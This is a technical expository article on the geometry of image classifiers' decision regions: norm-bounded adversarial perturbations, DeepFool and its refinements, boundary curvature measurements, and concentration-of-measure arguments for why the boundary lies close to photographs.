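# Norm-Bounded and Unrestricted Perturbations as Probes of Image Classifiers' Decision Regions

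## Decision regions, level sets and two kinds of perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goose" or "cleaver". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. A trained network returns a label for any array of pixel values, including static noise and images unlike any photograph, so it divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Accuracy on test photographs reveals little about the shape of these regions, because the photographs sample them only at scattered points. To learn more, researchers probe the classifier by changing an image in a controlled way and recording whether the prediction changes. Some keep the change within a small fixed size, while others allow large changes to the colour, the viewpoint or even the object in the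 picture.

### Scores, regions and level sets

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the list has d numbers, the image is a single point x in a space of d dimensions, and all possible images together fill a cube with sides of length 1. A classifier with K classes is a function f that turns x into K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the label is the class with the highest score. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, define the region of class i as the set of all inputs that receive label i:

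Rᵢ = {x : fᵢ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other class j}

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, use the now more common name, decision region. Both teams let x range over all real-valued arrays, so a region in their sense runs on past the cube, into arrays that no image file can store. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs at which the two tie for the highest score:

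Bᵢⱼ = {x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) ≥ fₖ(x) for every other class k}

It is normally a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, as a line is in a plane.

Networks usually convert their scores into confidences with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the K results are positive and add up to 1. Write pⱼ(x) for the confidence in class j. A level set collects the inputs with exactly the same confidence, and a superlevel set collects those with at least that confidence. In the notation of Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, slightly adapted, these are:

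L(c, j) = {x : pⱼ(x) = c}

L⁺(c, j) = {x : pⱼ(x) ≥ c}

The four sets are easy to see for a grey image of two pixels, with brightness x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right. The space of images is the unit square. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "brighter left" with score 4x₁ and "brighter right" with score 4x₂. The decision region of "brighter left" is the triangle where x₁ > x₂, and the boundary is the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The confidence in "brighter left" is 1/(1 + e^(−4(x₁ − x₂))), which depends only on the difference between the pixels. Its level set at 0.9 is the line x₁ − x₂ ≈ 0.55, parallel to the diagonal, and the superlevel set is the smaller triangle between that line and the corner (1, 0).

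Moving along the line changes the image but not the confidence, which changes fastest at right angles to the line. Balasubramanian and colleagues rely on the more general fact that the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is perpendicular to the level set wherever the gradient is not zero. An image of d numbers therefore has d − 1 independent directions at such a point in which a very small step hardly changes the confidence.

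With two classes, the decision boundary is the level set at 0.5. With a thousand classes, the highest confidence can be barely above 0.001, and the boundary cuts across many level sets. Any superlevel set of a class's confidence above 0.5 still lies wholly inside that class's decision region, because the confidences add up to 1 and no other class can have an equal or higher confidence.

Trained networks can produce regions much more complicated than two triangles. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) contains pictures of three-class problems in the plane where one region has a hole or consists of two separate pieces. Nobody can draw the corresponding picture for photographs. Fawzi and colleagues draw flat cross-sections instead, but two patches that look separate in a cross-section may be connected outside it.

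### Norm balls and the choice of ε

A norm measures the size of a change δ = x′ − x. Two norms dominate this research:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single number. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a starting image; it is round in ℓ2 and a small cube in ℓ∞. In the two-pixel example, the image (0.6, 0.4) lies 0.14 from the boundary in ℓ2 but only 0.1 in ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ limit allows both pixels to change by the full amount at once. In an image with d numbers, changing every number by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length √d times ε.

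A norm-bounded adversarial example is an input that lies inside the ball around a correctly classified image but receives a different label from the classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping the changed image inside the cube, and for every image they tried they found a change that was hard to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this slow search with a single step under an ℓ∞ limit. Their method computes how the network's error responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error.

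Keeping ε small lets researchers infer the correct label for an altered image that nobody has labelled. They call this the oracle label, and in practice it is the label people would give. Szegedy and colleagues took it as obvious that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit file discards them. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explained that asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the clean photograph's label to all nearby images. They should therefore make ε as large as they can while the copied label remains correct. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that the point is to keep the change imperceptible.

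The misconception, if it is one, is widespread. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) describes the norm as a stand-in for perceptibility. The difference matters when choosing ε. On Goodfellow's account, ε can allow plainly visible changes as long as people would still give the same label.

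Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, while the usual ε is 0.031, or about 8/255. They also found gaps well above the usual ε in three other collections, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images. These measurements cover only the images in the collections, so they do not rule out constructing an image of another class inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, did this for handwritten digits at larger values of ε.

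A single adversarial example proves that the boundary passes through the ball, but a failed search proves very little, because a better search might succeed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

Adversarial training turns the same search into a way of building classifiers. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem nested inside another:

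minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse. The inner problem is to search the ball around each training image for the most damaging change, by taking small steps that raise the loss and returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even the damaged image gets the original label. This training pushes the decision boundary out of the balls around the training images. In an early version on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They compared the procedure to having a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. Adversarial training therefore relies on the same assumption as the choice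 of ε, and if a ball does contain an image of another class, the network learns the wrong label for it.

### How much of image space a ball covers

Large classifiers often take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a cube with sides of 16/255, or about 0.063, so it fills (16/255)^150,528, or about 10^−181,000, of the image cube. It fills even less if some pixels start near black or white, where the image cube's boundary cuts off part of the ball. The ball still contains far too many images to check exhaustively, about 10^185,000, because each 8-bit value can take 17 settings inside it.

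Natural images also fill a negligible share of the cube, so the tiny share is not by itself a damning fact about norm-bounded probes. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, note that pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture. They estimate from the distances between neighbouring photographs that ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, has between 26 and 43 independent directions of variation, depending on how many neighbours they use. A smooth surface of 43 dimensions has zero volume in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

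A second estimate does not need such a surface. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, trained a model that can encode ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels in an average of 2.59 bits per value, where the raw file uses 8. That corresponds to about 6 possible settings for each value, compared with 256 in the raw file and 17 in the ball. On that count, photographs of this kind take up at most about 10 to the power of minus 80,000 of the cube at this resolution, while a single ball takes up about 10 to the power of minus 59,000. The exponents are rough because this calculation treats an average code length as a count of possible pictures, but they differ by about 21,000.

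Volume alone does not make the ball a poor probe, because most of the cube is noise that people would not label, and a classifier's behaviour there may be of little interest. A better objection is that the ball leaves out many images that people would give the same label as the original. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any of these norms. A picture of the same goose from another angle is even further away.

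### Two questions about every probe

The probes differ in whether they limit the distance from the starting image, and in whether the search is for a change in the model's label with the oracle label held fixed, or the reverse. A sensitivity failure occurs when only the model's label changes, and an invariance failure occurs when only the oracle label changes.

| | Oracle label fixed, model's label changes | Oracle label changes, model's label fixed |
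|---|---|---|
| **Distance limited** | A panda that the model labels "gibbon" | A 3 redrawn as a 5 that the model still labels "3" |
| **Distance not limited** | A fish on grass that the model labels "rabbit" | A picture of a terrier that the model labels "goose" |

Many surveys, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reproduce the panda from Goodfellow and colleagues, who changed the prediction of the network GoogLeNet by shifting each colour value by about one grey level out of 256. The digit is from Tramèr and colleagues, who turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering only 20 pixels. The distance limit here is on the number of pixels changed, known as the ℓ0 norm. Modas gives the fish as an example of a classifier relying on the background. If an animal appears where the training photographs usually show a different one, the classifier may label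 it according to the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues produced the terrier by altering a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, while a standard network kept predicting "goose" with very high confidence.

Without a distance limit, perturbations need some other restriction. Tramèr and colleagues observe that an unbounded invariance failure is otherwise trivial to find, because given an 8, any other digit that the model mistakes for an 8 qualifies. The same holds for sensitivity failures, since any misclassified test photograph of a goose would count as a failure for every correctly classified one. What researchers can learn from a large change depends on what they hold constant, and authors differ over what "unrestricted" should permit.

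A semantic transformation changes only a property that people have a word for, such as hue, rotation or background. A metamer is an image built to produce the same response in a model as another image with different pixels. A counterfactual image is a picture edited so that the classifier assigns it to a different, chosen class. Counterfactuals are hard to place in the table because the edit may or may not change what people see.

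Many unrestricted probes use a generative model, a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training photographs. In a generative adversarial network, one network turns a short list of random numbers into a picture while a second learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. The version that Pope and colleagues used turns 128 numbers into a 128 by 128 colour image, which has 49,152 values. A diffusion model, as Shen and colleagues describe it, trains on photographs mixed with increasing amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted part a little at a time.

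Either kind lets a researcher search over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels, so every pixel may change while the result still tends to look like a photograph. However, nothing guarantees that the picture still shows the intended object, and the researcher has no nearby photograph from which to copy a label, so people have to check what the results show.

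## Measuring how close the boundary lies to a photograph

A search with a fixed ε ends in a yes or a no: either it finds a differently labelled image inside the ball or it fails to. Researchers learn more by letting the radius vary and looking for the smallest change that alters the label. For a photograph x, the length of that change is the distance from x to the edge of its decision region:

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖₂ for which x + r receives a different label from x

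*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaced the slow search of Szegedy and colleagues with a short geometric calculation, also called DeepFool.

### Repeated linearisation

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and the shortest route to it runs at right angles to it, along w. The exact answer is:

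r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

For a linear classifier f(x) = wᵀx + b, the smallest perturbation in the L₂ norm that moves an image x to the decision boundary is r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂², and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. The two-pixel classifier that compares left and right brightness is linear, with f(x) = 4x₁ − 4x₂. At the image (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.8, w is (4, −4) and ‖w‖₂² is 32, so r is (−0.1, 0.1). The changed image, (0.5, 0.5), lies on the decision boundary, which is the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

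A neural network's score is not linear, but its gradient at any image gives a linear approximation that holds nearby. DeepFool solves the linear problem for the approximation, moves to the solution, takes a new gradient there, and repeats until the label changes:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

It then lengthens the total change by 2%, because the steps often end on the boundary and not beyond it.

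When the boundary is curved, the search can overestimate the distance to it, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let f(x) = x₂ − x₁², whose boundary is a parabola, and start from (0.2, 0.6), where f is 0.56. The gradient there is (−0.4, 1), with squared length 1.16, so the step is −(0.56/1.16) × (−0.4, 1), or about (0.193, −0.483). The new point is (0.393, 0.117), where f is about −0.037. The label has changed, so the search stops after one step of length 0.520. The nearest point of the parabola is (0.536, 0.287), only 0.459 from the start. Part of the excess is overshoot, since the step crosses the boundary after 94% of its length. The rest comes from the step's direction, which is perpendicular to the approximate boundary and not to the real one.

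In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found both errors in real networks. On CIFAR-10 they could usually shrink a DeepFool change by nearly a tenth before the original label returned, and many of the changes were clearly not perpendicular to the boundary. Their remedy is to turn the change towards the gradient at the point it has reached, then continue. In the parabola example, one such turn gives a direction that reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.463. On CIFAR-10 the median distance fell from 0.15 to 0.10, so DeepFool had overstated the typical distance by about half. The number of gradient computations per image rose from 14 to 32.

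With more than two classes, DeepFool makes the linear calculation for every rival class k. If c is the current class, the estimated distance to the boundary with k is:

|fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂

The algorithm steps towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, then recalculates. When the search is complete, it gives a distance, a direction and the name of a neighbouring class. If the change to the photograph is the shortest one that reaches the boundary, its direction is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary at that point, because otherwise moving the endpoint along the boundary could shorten the change.

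These results describe the boundary but not how confidence varies around it. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that, for two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, training with the usual cross-entropy loss and training with squared error lead to the same boundary but different scores. The cross-entropy score is equally steep everywhere, while the squared-error score is steepest at the boundary.

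Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard reported each distance as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length. On ImageNet, DeepFool's average was 0.19% for GoogLeNet and 0.27% for CaffeNet. The average was 2.3% for Network in Network on CIFAR-10 and 20% for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues gave 4.7% for GoogLeNet, about 25 times DeepFool's figure. The comparison is a little unfair to the one-step method, which changes every pixel by the same amount and used one ε for the whole dataset. Even so, using that method alone would have greatly overestimated the distance to the boundary.

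DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the true minimum either. A successful search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore run several minimum-norm methods on each image and keep the smallest change found.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

One distance locates one point on the boundary. To find out what the boundary does around that point, Fawzi and colleagues measured its curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet and Network in Network. They used the shortest change r to reach a boundary point z = x + r. They then asked how much the boundary bends as one moves away from z along it. Write F for the difference between the scores of the two tied classes and H for the table of its second derivatives. The curvature in a direction v along the boundary is:

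κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖₂² ‖∇F(z)‖₂)

A flat boundary has zero curvature in every direction. For both networks, the curvature was close to zero in nearly all directions. A few directions had clearly positive or negative curvature, with a bias towards negative values.

The most curved directions were similar from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected these directions around 100 training images, extracted the 200 directions that best summarised them, and found that the boundary near unseen images also curved strongly along the leading ones, which look like small striped patches. Noise confined to the 200 directions changed the label much more often than equally strong noise at right angles to them. Adversarial changes also lay disproportionately within these directions. The part of an average adversarial change inside them had 64% of the full length for LeNet and 60% for Network in Network,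 compared with 25% for random noise. That 25% is the value expected by chance, the square root of 200/3,072, because a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

Curvature can make a direction vulnerable. In the usual sign convention, positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image like the wall of a bowl, and negative curvature means that it bends away. A path at an angle to the shortest route reaches a boundary with positive curvature sooner than a flat one. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) used this to explain why one fixed change can alter the labels of most photographs. They scaled every image's distance to the boundary to 1 and assumed that, in most directions of some m-dimensional subspace, the boundary wraps around nearly every image with curvature at least κ. They then proved that there is a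 universal change of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, which gets shorter as the shared curvature increases. Their experiments found shared directions of positive curvature in trained networks, even though the average curvature over all directions tends to be negative.

### Fifty directions around each photograph

All these curvature measurements start from a single nearest point, so they do not show how many directions lead to a nearby boundary, or whether the boundary stays near between those directions. To find out, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared a ResNet-50 with a larger WideResNet-70, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly.

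Their search is greedy. It first finds the shortest label-changing perturbation it can, δ₁. Next it looks for the shortest one at right angles to δ₁, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50. The m-th search is the following problem, where L is the loss for the correct class and c a weight that the program adjusts as it runs:

minimise 1/L(x + δₘ) + c‖δₘ‖₂

subject to: x + δₘ has a different label, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, and δₘ is perpendicular to δ₁, …, δₘ₋₁

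The search itself should keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Some earlier work found perpendicular directions first and then clipped out-of-range values to 0 or 1, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues reran one such method on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained perpendicular.

The search found all 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary near these images cannot be a single flat sheet. The shortest path to a flat sheet is perpendicular to it, and any direction at right angles to that path runs parallel to the sheet and never meets it. An imprecise search might still find a second or third direction, but not 50 at similar distances. The boundary must therefore either curve or consist of several sheets, perhaps belonging to different neighbouring classes.

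The distance to the boundary grows slowly from one direction to the next. The image counts here are calculated from the accuracies the paper gives at fixed perturbation lengths. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the boundary lay within 0.25 of 98 of the 100 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. A perturbation of that length changes each colour value by about one grey level in 255 on average. The perturbations became noticeable only after the fiftieth direction.

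The boundary could still be close to the photograph along all fifty axes but far away in the directions between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the first m axes, for each m up to 50, by mixing the axes with random weights. They located the boundary along each direction by repeatedly halving an interval. The distances to the boundary along these directions also rose smoothly as m increased, fastest over the first few dimensions. In most cross-sections the boundary ran smoothly from one axis to the next, though in a minority it was much farther from the photograph between the axes.

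Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images. In the first direction, the boundary lay within 0.5 of all 100 images for the ordinary ResNet-50, but only 28 for the adversarially trained one. In the tenth direction, the counts were 100 and 4. Adversarial training also made the distances more similar across directions. The adversarially trained network's perturbations became visible at about the twentieth direction, and some of them made sense. For example, ships that the network relabelled as cars had acquired shapes like wheels. Architecture made much less difference than training.

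#### Curvature by the shape operator

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature with the shape operator, a standard tool of differential geometry. It describes how an arrow perpendicular to the boundary tilts as its foot moves a small distance along the surface in any direction. The arrow does not tilt on a plane, and on a sphere of radius R it tilts at the rate 1/R in every direction. In general, there is a set of mutually perpendicular directions, called the principal directions, in which the arrow tilts only forwards or backwards along its path. The rates of tilt in these directions are the principal curvatures, and a boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 of them. The team restricted the operator to the subspace spanned by the directions that the search had found.

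The method needs smooth second derivatives. With the common ReLU activation, a network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so the team trained versions with a smooth activation instead. They measured ten directions for each of 50 images. The average curvature was greater at boundary points between an image and its adversarial neighbour than at those between two ordinary test images. Curvature was also much more extreme inside the subspaces found by the search than inside random ones, consistent with the 2017 finding that curved and vulnerable directions coincide. Ordinary networks again tended towards negative curvature. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images.

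Despite this agreement, Paiton and colleagues dispute the formulas behind the older numbers. They tested several on spheres, whose curvatures are known. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis was off by about 150,000 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, whose curvatures are all 0.1. The formula, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, removes the part of H that points along the gradient but, as printed, does not first scale the gradient to length 1. Another older formula that does rescale the gradient came much closer. In all nine test cases, its average error is exactly what would result from adding one extra zero to a list of otherwise correct curvatures. The objection to the 2017 values therefore depends on whether the original program rescaled the gradient, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier results may be right for the cases studied.

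#### Which classes lie next door

Each direction also leads to a neighbouring class. For the images in each category, Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of the mix of neighbouring classes, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and rises as the directions spread more evenly over many classes. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for all of the ten classes except bird and ship.

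| Original class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet-70, ordinary | WideResNet-70, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Mean of all ten | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training surrounds images with a wider variety of classes, and that which classes these are depends less on similarity of meaning. The average supports the finding of wider variety, but the results for individual classes are inconsistent. In the WideResNet-70, variety rose for only six classes and fell for cat, and the mean increase was less than half as large. With 10 images per class and one trained copy of each network, chance may explain much of the result for any single class.

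### Pockets, protrusions and tilted sheets

The measurements are relevant to an old disagreement about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that these examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They compared the examples to rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but have zero probability of being drawn at random. As evidence, they contrasted random and deliberate changes to MNIST digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero.

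Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector on the same contrast. A natural image keeps its label under random noise but loses it after a few gradient steps, and they expected a tampered image to lack at least one of these properties. On ImageNet, the detector caught 49% of attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector, while wrongly flagging 20% of natural images. In their account, wrongly labelled regions surround each image, but very few directions lead to one within a short distance. Paiton and colleagues read this as a claim that the boundary has sharp protrusions towards the image.

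If pockets were isolated or protrusions sharp, random directions between the axes would often miss them. In the 2026 data, these directions mostly met the boundary at distances similar to those along the axes, so Paiton and colleagues reject both possibilities. The data support that conclusion, but nearby boundary could still be rare among all directions in the image space. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace, so noise must be about eight times as long as a deliberate step to move the image equally far within that subspace. A wide, continuous stretch of nearby boundary can therefore coexist with strong resistance to random noise if it occupies few of the available dimensions.

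Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already explained resistance to noise without invoking pockets. Photographs fill only a thin sheet of image space. A class boundary can separate two classes well where it crosses the sheet, yet tilt so far that it runs close alongside the sheet. A small step out of the sheet then crosses the boundary, but random noise rarely points in that direction. They showed that even a perfectly flat boundary can behave like this, and that it tilts when a classifier overfits features that vary little in the data. One flat, tilted boundary cannot account for fifty short perpendicular routes, because it supplies only one, but several tilted boundaries or a curved one could.

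### The limit of searching near photographs

A norm-bounded search gives evidence only about images within a distance ε of the tested photographs. Suppose two classifiers, f and g, give identical scores to all of these images. A search that uses only their labels and confidences within this region will take the same steps on both classifiers and stop at the same point. The two will have the same accuracy under attack at every radius up to ε, the same shortest perturbations wherever these are shorter than ε, and the same curvature at every boundary point within the region. They could still disagree about every image outside it, and no search limited to distance ε from these photographs would reveal it.

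For example, testing the two-pixel classifier at (0.6, 0.4) with an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2 would not detect a change that labels every image with a left pixel above 0.9 "brighter right". The change begins 0.3 away from the test image, so every query in the ball gets the same label as before, even though the "brighter left" region has shrunk by 19%.

The argument also applies to minimum-norm searches, which have no fixed ε, because we can set ε to the greatest distance at which the search queried the classifier. Everything beyond that distance remains untested. To learn about the rest of a region, a researcher has to test points outside the balls, as Fawzi and colleagues did when they looked for same-class paths between distant images.

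Real networks are not arbitrary functions, and training tends to produce similar solutions, so two networks with the same architecture and training data that behave alike inside the balls may well behave alike outside them. This is a hypothesis about training, and testing it requires images from outside the balls. Results at slightly larger radii are already a reason for caution. Scionis and colleagues took rankings of adversarially robust networks at the customary ε and recomputed them at other values. Under ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

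Enlarging the balls also creates a practical difficulty. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) observed that after long training, the loss gradient often came out as zero at points away from the boundary. The one-step gradient method then had no direction to follow, and it became much less effective at points not chosen for their closeness to the training data. They recommend a different kind of search for such points.

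The measurements are incomplete even close to the photographs. Paiton and colleagues measured 50 directions out of 3,072, or 1.6%, and chose them because the boundary was near. In the other 3,022 directions, the boundary may be much further away or absent. They also dropped every random ray that left the permitted pixel range before reaching the boundary, which for some subspaces removed up to 60% of the rays in the ordinary network and up to 40% in the adversarially trained one. Longer rays are more likely to leave the range, so the missing distances are probably greater on average than the recorded ones, and the boundary between the axes may not be as uniformly close as the published distributions suggest. The problem is worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of MNIST images, and in six-dimensional subspaces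 of the ordinary network, about 90% of the rays met the boundary only outside the valid range.

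## Why a nearby boundary says little about the size of a region

The searches in the previous section usually found the boundary very close to the photograph. In two or three dimensions, a region whose points nearly all lie very close to its edge must be small or thin. In the 150,528 dimensions of a larger photograph, it can be as big as the whole image cube. In a cube with that many dimensions and sides of length 1, the points more than 0.001 from every face form a smaller cube with sides of 0.998. The smaller cube fills only 0.998^150,528, or about 10^−131, of the original, so practically all of the volume is within 0.001 of a face.

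In high dimensions, most of the volume of any bounded region, not only a cube, lies near its boundary. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show this in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* using a classical inequality about volumes. If a region lies inside a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the points more than ε from its boundary make up at most about e^(−dε) of its volume.

Concentration of measure is the corresponding fact about probability. In a concentrated distribution, any set that holds even 1% of the probability lies close to almost every point. The surface of a sphere is the standard example. On a sphere of radius 1, the band within 0.12 of the plane through the equator covers 12% of the surface in three dimensions and more than 99% in 500 dimensions.

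### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset in which they could calculate this effect. They drew points at random from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. A perfect classifier only has to check whether the point is more than, say, 1.15 from the centre.

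Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points. It then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without a mistake, which puts its error rate on either sphere below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. The team next searched for errors by moving a point in small steps that raised the loss, rescaling it to its original length after each step. The rescaling kept the point on its sphere, so its correct label stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they could find was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

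The team then proved a theorem that connects the two measurements. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, the normal quantile. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, with μ at most one half, then:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d

The proof starts from an older geometric result that, of all error sets with share μ, the one with the greatest average distance from points on the sphere is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so a cap with share μ begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d above the equator. Most points are close to the equator, so the average distance to the cap is about the same as this height. For μ = 1%, it is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528, so even errors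 gathered around one pole are close to typical points.

The theorem also limits how large an error set can be, given the average distance to it. In 500 dimensions, if that distance is 0.18, errors can make up at most about 0.003% of the sphere. The network's actual error share was at least 100 times smaller. The share has no lower limit, because errors scattered thinly over the sphere could be just as near and take up almost none of it.

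Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, the distance to its nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for its error rate, so unusually jagged boundaries did not cause the short distances. The errors were also avoidable on this data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. Nearly all points on the inner sphere link up, while those on the outer sphere, typically 1.84 apart, stay isolated. The resulting classifier makes almost no errors on either ordinary or adversarial points.

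### Random noise and a flat boundary

A similar calculation applies to noise around a single photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider the case where the wrongly labelled images form a half-space, everything beyond a flat boundary. D is the distance from the photograph to this boundary, and w is the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. The noise η adds an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to each number in the image.

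The noisy image is mislabelled only if it has moved more than D along w, so only if w·η > D. The quantity w·η is a weighted sum of independent normal values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It is therefore normal with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the error rate is μ, then:

μ = 1 − Φ(D/σ), and so D = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

If the noise has σ = 0.1, a heavy grain of about 25 grey levels, and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away, which is σ times 2.33, the normal quantile of 0.99. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, or about 39 for an image of 150,528 numbers. A random step of length 39 leaves the label unchanged 99% of the time, although a step 167 times shorter in the right direction would change it. Spread evenly over the image, that shorter step alters each number by about 0.15 of a grey level. At the same σ and error rate, the boundary is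 also 0.23 away for the smaller images of CIFAR-10, but the typical length of the noise is only 5.5.

The formula for D depends on the half-space assumption. Suppose instead that a classifier is wrong only outside a ball centered on the photograph, with a radius of about 39, chosen so that 1% of noisy images fall outside. The error rate is the same, but the photograph is now about 39 from the nearest error. For an error region of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). In the ball example, this median distance is about 0.16.

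To test the half-space picture, Ford and colleagues estimated the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each test image, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances to that error were close to the prediction. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained network, whose boundary was farther away than predicted.

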